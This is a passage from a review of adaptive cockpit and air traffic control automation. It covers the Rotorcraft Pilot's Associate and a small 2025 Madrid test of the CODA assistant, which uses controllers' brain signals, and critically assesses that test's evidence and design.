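The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army research programme of the 1990s, came closer to the original idea of an aid that follows the crew's needs. Its Cockpit Information Manager used the actions of the helicopter's two pilots and the state of the mission to infer what the pilots were trying to do, then selected displays and took on tasks accordingly. A small panel showed its estimate of the mission phase and each pilot's task, and the pilots could press a button to correct it. The Army tested the system in simulators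 and in flight.

This arrangement dealt with the main weakness of inferring intentions, which is that the machine may be wrong. A pilot who saw the wrong task on the panel could correct the estimate instead of undoing each unwanted change it caused.

Ground collision avoidance, emergency braking and the Aegis defence system also rely on events or rules that the crew has set in advance. None of them uses a brain or heart signal as a trigger, as the two experiments with the strongest support for good timing did. The laboratory evidence is therefore strongest for a design that engineers have hardly used.

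### An assistant that predicts the controller's state

A European research project has tried to bring physiological triggers closer to use in air traffic control. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, describes a test of the project's system, the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA). The system estimates the controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance from brain signals, and predicts how these states, the traffic and the controller's tasks will change. It then proposes flights that an artificial intelligence (AI) tool could manage.

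Four controllers tested CODA in Madrid in March 2025. They worked with realistic traffic and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. Traffic increased gradually in one scenario, decreased gradually in another, and had two sharp peaks in a third. At the low level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the high level, CODA assigned the flights itself, but the controller could take them back. Yellow circles marked the flights under the AI tool's control.

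Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts in peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which he attributes partly to the controllers still learning the system and partly to the need to monitor the aircraft that the AI tool managed. Predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonably accurate, but predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time.

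With four participants, these results can show that the system works well enough to test, but not that it improves performance. Bonelli gives no figures for the improvements and does not say what the researchers compared CODA with. The presentation predicts that CODA will probably increase the number of flights a sector can handle, although the test found no measurable effect on this.

CODA's own summary of the results does list workload among the improvements. The summary also covers a workshop and a smaller simulation, which may explain why it differs from the results of the main test in Madrid. Still, a reader who saw only the summary would get the wrong impression of how the main test affected workload, the outcome that adaptive automation is most supposed to improve.

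The project's 2026 paper does not add an evaluation. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, explain the design and state that they did not set out to measure its effect on performance. They worked with experienced controllers to define three modes:

- Manual: CODA monitors the situation and informs the controller.
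- Proactive-Light: CODA recommends handing over a task, and the controller confirms.
- Proactive-Strong: CODA starts the handover and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

Under the design, the controller remains responsible for separating aircraft, and CODA may take over only less critical supporting tasks. According to Veyrié and colleagues, this restriction helps keep authority with the controller, discourage misplaced reliance on the automation and preserve monitoring skill. But for technical reasons, the prototype in Madrid handed whole flights to the AI tool. A controller responsible for keeping all aircraft apart still has to watch the flights the tool manages, which would help to explain why workload did not fall. Handing over individual tasks, such as accepting aircraft into the sector, might relieve the controller more.

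A larger test could compare the two approaches. It would also need a condition in which the AI tool did the same amount of work at times unrelated to the controller's state. Without this condition, even a clear improvement would not show that using the brain signals had helped.
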